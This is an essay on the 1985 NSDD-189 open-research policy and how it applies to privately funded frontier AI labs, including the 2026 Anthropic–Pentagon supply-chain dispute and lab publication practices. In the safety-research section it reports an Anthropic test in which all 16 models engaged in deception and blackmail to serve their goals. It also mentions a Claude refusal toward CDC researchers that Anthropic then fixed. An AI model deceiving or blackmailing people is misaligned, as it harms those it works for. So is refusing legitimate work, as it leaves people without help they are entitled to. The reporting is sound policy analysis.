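# The fundamental research bargain and privately funded frontier AI labs

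## What the Cold War bargain exchanged

The fundamental research bargain is the United States policy that the results of federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them. President Ronald Reagan set it out on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Proprietary research is work whose results the owner withholds for commercial reasons. Classification is a formal government decision that information is secret, with legal penalties for disclosing it. Universities and security officials had argued for several years over how much American science was helping the Soviet military, and the directive settled the dispute, at least formally.

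A similar question now arises about frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies pay for their own research and keep much of it unpublished. The two things they produce that matter most for security are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train or run models better, which a researcher can often carry away in memory. The Cold War settlement was built around professors and grants, and whether it has any bearing on weights or insights depends on what it exchanged.

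### The dispute of the early 1980s

The fullest account of the quarrel is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the "Corson Report" after its panel's chair, Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Officials of the time voiced their alarm in public. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet collection of Western know-how to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said the weaknesses it exploited included academics' dislike of regulation. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that the Soviets had mostly failed to reciprocate in scientific exchanges. The Defense Department had already warned in 1981 that the Soviets were after Western technology "by any and all means" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 1983).

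Spying was not new, but the Corson panel gave four reasons for the alarm at that moment. The American military lead seemed to be shrinking. Weapons had come to depend on work close to the research frontier. Détente had multiplied trade and scientific exchanges, which created more opportunities for leaks. And a growing share of important technology was dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, and companies with no military purpose paid for much of it. The panel observed that in some of those areas the government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge, so classification and conditions in research contracts might no longer be enough.

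Existing controls dealt mainly with hardware and documents of obvious military value, but officials now stretched them to cover conversations, visits and conference papers. Their main tool was export law, in particular the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. Export law also covers "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a seminar can count as an export.

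Universities found the resulting restrictions hard to accept. Physics Today reported in 1981 that the Commerce Department had told Cornell to guarantee that an Eastern European visitor in electrical engineering would receive only information in the public domain. Cornell thought the condition unworkable and unfair to the visitor, and withdrew the invitation. The State Department asked the University of Minnesota to keep a Chinese scholar away from unpublished government-funded work. In a reply that the National Academies reprinted, the university called the restrictions sweeping and open to almost any interpretation, including a retroactive one.

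The best-known episode came in August 1982, at a symposium on optics in San Diego. The night before it opened, according to Physics Today, the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that some presentations might violate export rules. Defense officials then warned speakers in person. The programme lost more than 150 of its 626 papers. Ackland and Atlas (1982), in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, described how one speaker, the physicist Hajime Sakai, was ordered not to present two papers although his government-funded research was unclassified and, he said, drew on open literature and his own experiment. Most of the lost papers came from government employees or from work funded by the Defense Department. The department could have reviewed them months earlier, and the National Academies panel noted that nobody had explained why it did not.

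### The Corson panel's evidence

The panel grew out of talks in March 1982 between the Academies and the Defense Department, which helped pay for the study. Its 19 members had backgrounds in government and industry as well as universities. National Academies records list William Perry, a former under secretary of defense for research and engineering, Samuel Phillips, a former director of the National Security Agency, and John Deutch, a former under secretary of energy. Other members included the presidents of Columbia, Michigan and Rice and executives from technology firms such as Varian Associates and ITEK. Under its terms of reference, the panel could examine fields such as artificial intelligence, cryptology and very fast integrated circuits, but not the proprietary concerns of industry.

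Intelligence officials gave the panel three briefings at the secret level. Six members with the highest clearance had two further meetings, and an unclassified version of their findings survives. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, reported a serious flow of militarily relevant technology to the Soviet Union, but universities and open communication appeared to be "a very small part" of it. They endorsed a senior intelligence official's breakdown of how the Soviets had acquired militarily useful technology from the West. Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 70 percent of the acquisitions. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open-source publications, and a very small percentage from exchanges of scientists and students. An interagency committee that screened exchange programmes thought only about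 7 percent of them worth a formal review, and saw significant problems in about a third of those, or roughly 2 percent of the total.

The full National Academies panel reached the same conclusion. It found no documented example of open scientific communication directly causing a significant loss among the cases it examined. Equipment sales, espionage, illegal trade and resale through third countries had all done more damage.

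Deutch and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this evidence. The intelligence agencies had concentrated on the larger channels and, apart from visitors from Communist countries, had never looked specifically at open communication. Evidence was therefore missing partly because few people had searched for it, though tracing a particular Soviet weapon back to a particular conversation would have been very difficult in any case. Deutch and colleagues also warned that Soviet interest in universities was growing. The findings support the claim that open science leaked less than other channels, which is weaker than the claim that it leaked little of value.

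The weaker claim was enough, because the panel's case for openness did not require leaks to be harmless. The panel called its position "security by accomplishment", as opposed to security through secrecy. Open publication exposes errors, lets researchers build on the newest work and carries methods from one field to another. Adversaries read the same journals, but American industry could absorb new science faster than Soviet industry, where secrecy separated researchers from weapons designers. A published result would therefore, on balance, help the United States more. The panel's favourite example was the transistor. The free spread of information about it in the early 1950s did much to create American superiority in electronics. Secrecy also lost its value over time, because others would make the same discoveries, and a rival government that merely learned a thing was possible had most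 of what it needed to start.

Know-how was the difficult case because, the panel reasoned, the practical "recipe" for making something work often has direct military use, whereas a published scientific result seldom does. People pick up know-how by working for a long time beside those who have it, and university laboratories were beginning to produce more of it, most visibly in microelectronics. The panel was prepared to accept limited restrictions short of classification for a few such gray areas, written into research contracts and subject to strict criteria. It wanted no restrictions on the great majority of university research, basic or applied.

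The dispute continued through the three years before the directive. According to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, the presidents of 12 scientific and engineering societies protested to Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger that his department was in effect creating a new category of information, unclassified but open only to a limited audience.

### NSDD-189, clause by clause

The operative part of NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is a single paragraph. It follows a definition and a short background that cites the Corson panel.

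It covers information produced in federally funded fundamental research "at colleges, universities, and laboratories". The word "laboratories" has no qualifier, so a company laboratory's publishable work on a federal grant could arguably be covered, but work the company funds itself is not.

Fundamental research is defined as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition distinguishes this from "proprietary research" and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results people ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons. Research qualifies because of what normally happens to its results, regardless of its subject or how dangerous it is. If a university group and a company ran the same experiment, only the one that meant to publish would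 be doing fundamental research. The promise was therefore designed from the start to exclude work that companies kept to themselves.

The directive then sets a default that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The next sentence gives this heavily qualified aspiration force by making classification the mechanism for controlling information from federally funded fundamental research where national security requires control. The choice of classification is central to the directive because it involves a named authority, a definite decision and a known penalty, none of which come with a telegram the night before a conference. The directive also leaves out the gray area that the Corson panel had been willing to tolerate, and in this respect it is more absolute than the advice it drew on.

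Each agency must also determine whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, so that a researcher can decline secret work before starting it. This guarantee is incomplete because agencies must also review existing awards periodically, and they might classify a project that began in the open.

The directive's last sentence forbids any restriction on the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Critics immediately saw this exception as a loophole. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive, which stressed that agencies could still control unclassified information wherever a statute expressly gave them that power. The memorandum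 didn't mention the value of openness or the need for caution. The criticism has force because export controls, which were used in the San Diego affair, rest on statute. A separate exclusion for fundamental research in the export regulations has protected researchers from these controls more than the directive has. The Federation of American Scientists noted after Corson's death that Harold Relyea, in his book *Silencing Science*, also thought the directive reflected the Corson Report imperfectly.

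### What each side gave and received

"Bargain" is a later description of the arrangement. Nobody signed an agreement, and universities were not parties to the presidential directive, but the terms are easy to reconstruct.

The government gave up improvised restrictions such as late warnings, limits on unclassified papers, and requests that universities police visitors. It accepted that some findings would reach the Soviet Union. In return, it kept the cooperation of the universities, which trained its future scientists and might otherwise have avoided sensitive fields. It also kept classification, its statutory powers and its control of funding. An agency concerned about a project's risks could classify the project or decline to fund it.

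Researchers gained predictability, because they could publish, teach and discuss with foreign colleagues any work that was not classified. In return, they accepted that the state could classify research it paid for, and that a university unwilling to work in secret would have to turn down some projects. They also had to keep their results open, although few professors in 1985 would have considered that a concession. A group that withheld results for a commercial sponsor was no longer doing fundamental research as the directive defined it.

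### Reaffirmation and erosion

NSDD-189 states one administration's policy, and it has lasted because later administrations chose to keep it. After the September 2001 attacks, Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, wrote that it would remain in effect while the government reviewed the export rules that affect basic research. The Congressional Research Service's 2006 report *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* quotes her letter and treats the directive as current policy. The report also contains evidence that practice had drifted from the directive. Two university associations had counted 103 clauses on prepublication review in awards offered to a sample of 20 universities over six months. John Marburger, the White House science adviser, had maintained that the Defense Department's use of such clauses was consistent with earlier policy.

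Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, reaffirmed the directive in 2010. That year the Obama administration introduced "controlled unclassified information", a set of broad labels for material that is sensitive but not secret. According to the National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023), this blurred the lines around fundamental research. Later requests for reaffirmation suggest that the directive's supporters did not think it secure. In a 2019 report to the National Science Foundation, JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, recommended that the foundation support a reaffirmation of NSDD-189 and discourage the use of the new labels to build intermediate barriers around areas of fundamental research. *Reclaiming the Future* (Aiken, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association,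 asked Congress for a resolution to the same effect.

The directive still applies to universities, but the conditions around it have tightened. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), an overview published in March by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls NSDD-189 "still-current" but says there is pressure on its premise that openness is a strategic advantage. Since the presidential memorandum NSPM-33 was issued in January 2021, federal agencies have demanded fuller disclosure of foreign ties, and institutions with large federal research budgets have had to set up formal security programmes. According to the Association of American Universities, the defense authorization act for 2025 bars Defense Department money for universities that conduct fundamental research with foreign institutions on a list of problematic entities.

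Research security measures came faster in 2026. In January, the Department of War, until recently the Defense Department, announced a shared repository of risk reviews and plans for automated vetting and continuous monitoring (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). It later ordered 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to audit their ties with foreign entities of concern and report by 31 August or risk losing eligibility for research funds, according to ThePrint's *US’ new science strategy tightens China-linked research ties at universities* (2026). The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, extends this approach with vetting of proposals and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities. It also promises to reduce over-classification where secrecy keeps capable people out of security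 work.

Most of these measures regulate collaborators and money, and a professor who clears the vetting may still publish everything. It is debatable whether they comply with the directive, because its last sentence protects the "conduct" of research as well as the reporting, and a rule about whom one may work with is a rule about conduct. Where Congress has enacted the rule, though, the statutory exception covers it. Critics identified this loophole in 1986, and much of the current regulation relies on it.

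### Three assumptions

The settlement took three things for granted, and each looks different when the researcher works for a frontier AI lab.

One assumption is that the government funds the research. The National Academies panel concentrated on government-supported research because it thought security concerns were most likely to arise there. Grants also made the policy practical to apply, because an agency had a file on the project and could decide on secrecy before the award, and the researcher had agreed to terms. When a company finances its own work, there is no award before which an agency can make that decision. The panel had noticed in 1982 that commercial research was slipping out of the government's reach, so the assumption was already weakening when Reagan signed the directive.

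The bargain also assumes that the results are meant for publication. Security by accomplishment works only if many people read the paper, correct it and build on it. An algorithmic insight that stays inside one company gets no outside review and helps no other American laboratory, so the panel's main reason for tolerating leaks does not apply to it. There may be other good reasons to leave such work alone.

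The bargain also assumed a bright line, so that anyone could tell in advance whether a piece of work was restricted or free. The panel doubted that such a line could hold everywhere, mainly because of fields where discoveries are quickly applied and the valuable part is know-how. Algorithmic insights fit that description well. The panel did not have to consider model weights, which are neither papers nor machines. A recipient can use a copy of them directly while understanding little of the research behind them.

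NSDD-189 limits the restrictions that federal agencies may place on research they fund. It does not cover research they do not fund, so it neither protects a company lab's unpublished results from restriction nor authorises anyone to restrict them.

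## Federal funding and what replaces it

The fundamental research bargain took effect when an agency awarded a grant. The White House directive put the decision on secrecy before the award, so the decision had a deadline and someone was responsible for it. The contract then set out the terms. A university that disliked them could argue with the agency, ask it to remove a clause, or turn down the money. This needed no new law, because a funder can attach conditions to its own money.

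### From proposal to publication

When a university group seeks federal money to study, for example, a cheaper way of training neural networks, the government is involved from the application onwards. In September 2025, COGR, an association of research universities, compared agencies' requirements, which include disclosure forms, risk assessments, staff training and certified security programmes. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asks for biographical sketches and a list of each senior researcher's other funding. It also uses a Defense Department decision matrix to judge whether a fundamental research proposal carries a risk of foreign influence that needs mitigating, and officials can demand changes before the research begins.

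The agency then decides whether to classify the project. For much of basic science, this has been close to a formality. The National Science Foundation (NSF) told grantees in its 2002 grant manual that it had no authority of its own to classify information, did not normally support classified projects and expected classifiable results only in very rare instances. A defense agency can choose more freely whether to fund the project as secret work, fund it as open work or decline it.

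If the award is open, the group hires students, does the research and reports its progress. The agency may reconsider whether the work should be secret. Unless it decides that it should, the group publishes, and by then the agency has usually known for some time what the group would publish.

At a frontier AI lab, a researcher with the same idea takes it to a manager, who allots computing time. No agency reads the proposal, so no official asks about collaborators or decides whether the results should be secret. The company then buys or rents chips and data-centre space. A new site needs government permits and a supply of power, but the officials who issue permits look at land, emissions and the grid, and have little reason to ask what the machines will compute. During training, the company owes no funder a progress report. Its own staff test the finished model, and the government takes part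 only where the lab has agreed to testing before release. The company alone decides whether to publish the method, sell access to the model or keep both to itself.

The newer research security rules do not close this gap. NSPM-33, the 2021 White House memorandum behind many of them, is meant to protect "United States Government-supported Research and Development". The required disclosures are part of applications for federal research money, so a company that takes none does not make them.

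The government would probably find it difficult to regain influence over frontier AI labs by funding them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between the two. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. A share sale and a supply contract are different kinds of money, but the gap shows that a lab looks to investors to fund its next training run. A lab financed on this scale can keep training models after losing a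 federal contract, while a university laboratory that loses its main federal grant may have to close.

### The remaining levers

Procurement is the nearest thing to a grant, because a purchase contract can also carry conditions. Classified contracts carry more of them. A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, which is official permission to handle classified material, and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting one at the Top Secret level. Such vetting gives officials a close look at a supplier, but the duties that follow apply to the classified project and not to the company's commercial training runs.

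The government also controls things that a lab cannot buy elsewhere, such as classified data and the expertise of the nuclear weapons laboratories, and it can withdraw access quickly. In March 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. This control gives the government considerable leverage over labs' national security work, but much less over ordinary training, which the large labs do on computers they own or rent.

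Withholding permits for sites and power could hurt labs more, since a delayed grid connection can hold up a data centre for months. But permits are a clumsy way to govern research. States and localities issue many of them, and an official who made a building permit conditional on keeping an algorithm secret would probably be sued. Officials also issue permits long before anyone knows what researchers will learn from a particular training run.

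### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most direct test of procurement came in 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used versions built for national security work. A special usage policy for Pentagon users, looser than the commercial one, allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon granted the company its clearance and signed the $200 million agreement.

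In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to include such a clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

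Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger and indispensable. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

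In a social media post the following afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company. The formal determination followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. In it, Michael called Anthropic's behaviour "increasingly hostile" and warned that the company might alter or disable its model during a military operation. The next day he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

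### Two courts, two statutes

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The California case concerned a law that Congress passed in 2010 because it feared sabotage in a globalised technology industry. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might use the supplier's products to subvert those systems. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

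The technical evidence also supported Anthropic's case. The company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. The law also did not permit a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the department could buy AI from any supplier it chose.

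The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the government.

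Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that FASCSA, the 2018 law, covers the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may interfere with a system. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched a deployed model. It acknowledged that the department had skipped the procedures the law requires before an exclusion, but considered the error harmless. According to the law firm Steptoe in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as the 2010 law.

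The courts also read the same incidents differently. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. According to the California ruling, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In Lin's account of the operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit had only to decide whether the secretary's concern was reasonable, and weaker evidence can satisfy that test.

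The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that Anthropic was punished for its public statements, while the appeals court found that the company was excluded because it refused a contract term and that the exclusion was unrelated to its advocacy. If the appeals court is right, an agency may treat a supplier's refusal of contract terms as a security risk in itself. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* describes how the government could use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

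The department's position has a serious argument behind it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials answerable to the president and the public must control the conduct of war, and that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander who depends on a model has good reason to worry that it might refuse an instruction. This is a strong reason to buy a different model, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons systems that contractors build. But it has little bearing on whether a company that sells boots to the army may use Claude for its accounting.

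Both rulings were still in effect in late November 2026. The permanent injunction from California blocked the wider ban, but the FASCSA exclusion allowed the Pentagon to direct contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

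### Procurement as a substitute for grant terms

The disputed clause concerned how the Pentagon could use a finished product. Signing it would not have given the government any say over Anthropic's research, hiring, publications or protection of its model weights. An agency could try to put conditions on these in a purchase contract, but a supplier that refused them would lose only the sale.

The government tried to make refusal cost much more than that. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would remove 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to its business with other customers, and the California ruling removed the broadest part of that threat. The remaining measures are still a problem for a supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's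 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who builds on Anthropic's models. The November share sale succeeded, which suggests that investors thought the company could bear the exclusion. But they bought after the wider ban was blocked, so the sale is poor evidence of how Anthropic would have fared under the full set of measures.

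None of the measures restricted research. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before making the model available outside the company, while the government was defending in court its decision to cut the company off. It later gave government partners access, and according to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Officials learned about Mythos early because Anthropic chose to tell them, whereas a university on a federal grant would have been required to report to its funder.

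The episode also lacked the predictability that made grant terms tolerable. Anthropic had worked for two years under restrictions that the department accepted, then learned of its penalty from social media before the department had completed the required findings. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. This fear may well persuade companies with large defense businesses to accept the department's terms, but it gives a lab that earns its revenue elsewhere a reason to keep the Pentagon a small customer.

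### What the labs owe to public science

The labs are partly inside the exchange. University researchers worked on neural networks and reinforcement learning for decades before frontier labs existed, often on public grants. The labs recruit from the departments those grants support, and they sell to the state. If the public paid for the uncertain early stages, it can reasonably ask for something in return now that the results are valuable.

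This is persuasive as a claim about fairness, and Congress could cite it in support of new obligations. But it gives an agency no authority over a lab today, largely because of the bargain itself. Openness meant that anyone could use the results of fundamental research for free, including a company that intended to keep its own improvements secret, so the government cannot now demand something in return for that use.

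The government gains no more leverage over the labs when they hire researchers trained with public money. Grant conditions apply to a project, so they don't follow a graduate who joins a lab. The government could threaten to fund the training of fewer researchers, but doing so would harm universities well before it inconvenienced the companies.

The argument that something has replaced federal funding is strongest for sales to the government, which create duties on both sides. But a contract binds a lab only to its stated terms, and only for as long as the lab wants the business. The terms of the fundamental research bargain would apply in full again only if a lab took a federal grant for research it meant to publish, and then only to that project.

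## Publication: how much frontier work is still shared

NSDD-189 does not cover research that a company pays for itself, but the company could still publish its results routinely, as the directive expects scientists to do. AI companies used to do this often. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and rival companies built their products on it.

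As of late 2026, how much a frontier lab publishes depends on the kind of result. Labs produce training methods, model weights, safety research, evaluation results and, increasingly, scientific findings made with their models. A lab may publish a mathematical proof in full but disclose almost nothing about how it trained the model that found it.

### Training methods

A training method covers the choice of data, the model's design, the amount of computing and the order of the training stages. The most systematic evidence on how much companies disclose about these comes from an annual scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each recording whether a company has made a particular fact public. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers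 searched public documents. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute the results.

Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing and code. Companies met 9.2 of them on average, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI met at most three each. The table shows the share of indicators that each of six companies met in four areas.

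| Company and model | Acquiring data | Properties of the data | Computing | Design of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but this probably exaggerates the change. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution because the criteria changed between editions. Wan and colleagues also added companies that scored poorly, such as xAI, and only 7 companies sent in reports, down from 14. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from facts that companies first disclosed in their reports that year. Some of the decline is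 real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 scores describe models current in May 2025, and that edition was still the latest in October 2026.

Broader surveys also show limited disclosure. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes more than 90 percent of notable models to industry and describes the most capable systems as the least transparent. According to a Fudan University summary, developers released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them without training code and only 4 as fully open source. United Nations University notes that reported parameter counts (the number of weights in a model) have stayed near a trillion for three years while independent estimates of training compute have kept rising. The public figures probably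 no longer include the largest models.

Meanwhile, the total number of AI publications kept growing, according to the same Stanford chapter. That total is little evidence of how much frontier labs publish, because a field can publish more while its frontier labs publish less. Calculating the share of its research that a lab publishes also requires knowing how much research it does, which only the lab knows.

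The clearest account of a lab changing its publication rules is about Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by the institute's directors and a colleague, adds that DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models. The embargo only delays papers, but six months is long enough in this field that competitors may no longer need a method when it appears.

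Chinese labs disclose more about their methods. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 explained how the company trained a model to reason using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. DeepSeek and Alibaba each met three quarters of the indicators on model design, while OpenAI and Google met none. But both Chinese companies disclosed little about their data, and DeepSeek scored zero in all but two of the areas concerning what happens after release. United Nations University reports that China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, although these counts include papers from universities. American labs gain less by keeping a method secret because a Chinese competitor may publish something similar. It is unclear whether Chinese labs publish their best methods or only those they lose little by sharing.

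### Model weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally keep the weights of their flagship models private and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's computers. API access was the most common form of release among the models that the AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of the flagship models that Wan and colleagues scored.

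Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, are not far behind closed ones. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a ranking from 1 September has closed models in the top four places and open models in the next four. Mozilla puts the lag at about four months, which is the time another developer needs to produce an open model of similar ability. The lag is not a delay before the closed model's own weights are released, since developers never release the weights of most closed flagships.

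Open weights are also less than a full publication. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, study how it works inside and retrain it for a new purpose, but can't work out from the weights alone what data it was trained on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Mozilla does describe a Swiss national model released with its weights, data and training code. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers, an arrangement much closer to the one NSDD-189 was written for.

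### Safety research and evaluation results

Frontier labs publish a good deal of safety research, including findings that embarrass them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites an Anthropic test of 16 leading models, including Anthropic's own Claude. All 16 engaged in deception and even blackmail when it served their goals.

The labs also hold back some safety research, but there is little good evidence of how much. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. DeepMind's wariness about unflattering papers, reported by the Financial Times, could extend to safety findings too. The other evidence is mainly informal accounts from unnamed staff, which differ. Some former OpenAI employees describe needing a growing number of approvals to publish, while Anthropic researchers say they are generally free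 to publish.

None of these accounts establishes why labs withhold research. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next experiment, and many internal results are too minor to justify it. Some results are dangerous to share, such as a reliable way of defeating a model's safeguards. Others are useful both for safety and for building stronger models. This is often true of work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, which a lab might withhold out of caution or to keep a competitive advantage. The evidence supports the claim that labs keep some safety research private, but it cannot show whether any of that research would have changed what other labs do.

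Companies usually publish a model's scores on ability and safety tests when they release it. Most of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored reported tests of abilities and risks. But no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, or gave outsiders what they needed to repeat its safeguard tests. Outside evaluators see more, but they may need the company's approval to publish their reports.

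The timing of publication matters as much as the detail. AI Frontiers points out that models spend months in internal use before release. If a company publishes its test results only at launch, outsiders learn nothing about a model while the company's staff already rely on it.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

Labs have shared scientific findings most freely. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Next Web reported that the collection includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, and that OpenAI warned that results without a formal check may contain errors.

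In a comparable case at Anthropic, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library said they had formally verified the proof.

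Mathematics suits this kind of release unusually well because readers can check a proof without knowing how it was found or having access to the model. The manuscripts show that the model can produce many proofs, but not how many problems it failed on, how much computing each success required or how much help people gave. Other mathematicians can use the theorems in their own work, but they can't use the model on new problems.

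### Pretraining figures from OpenAI

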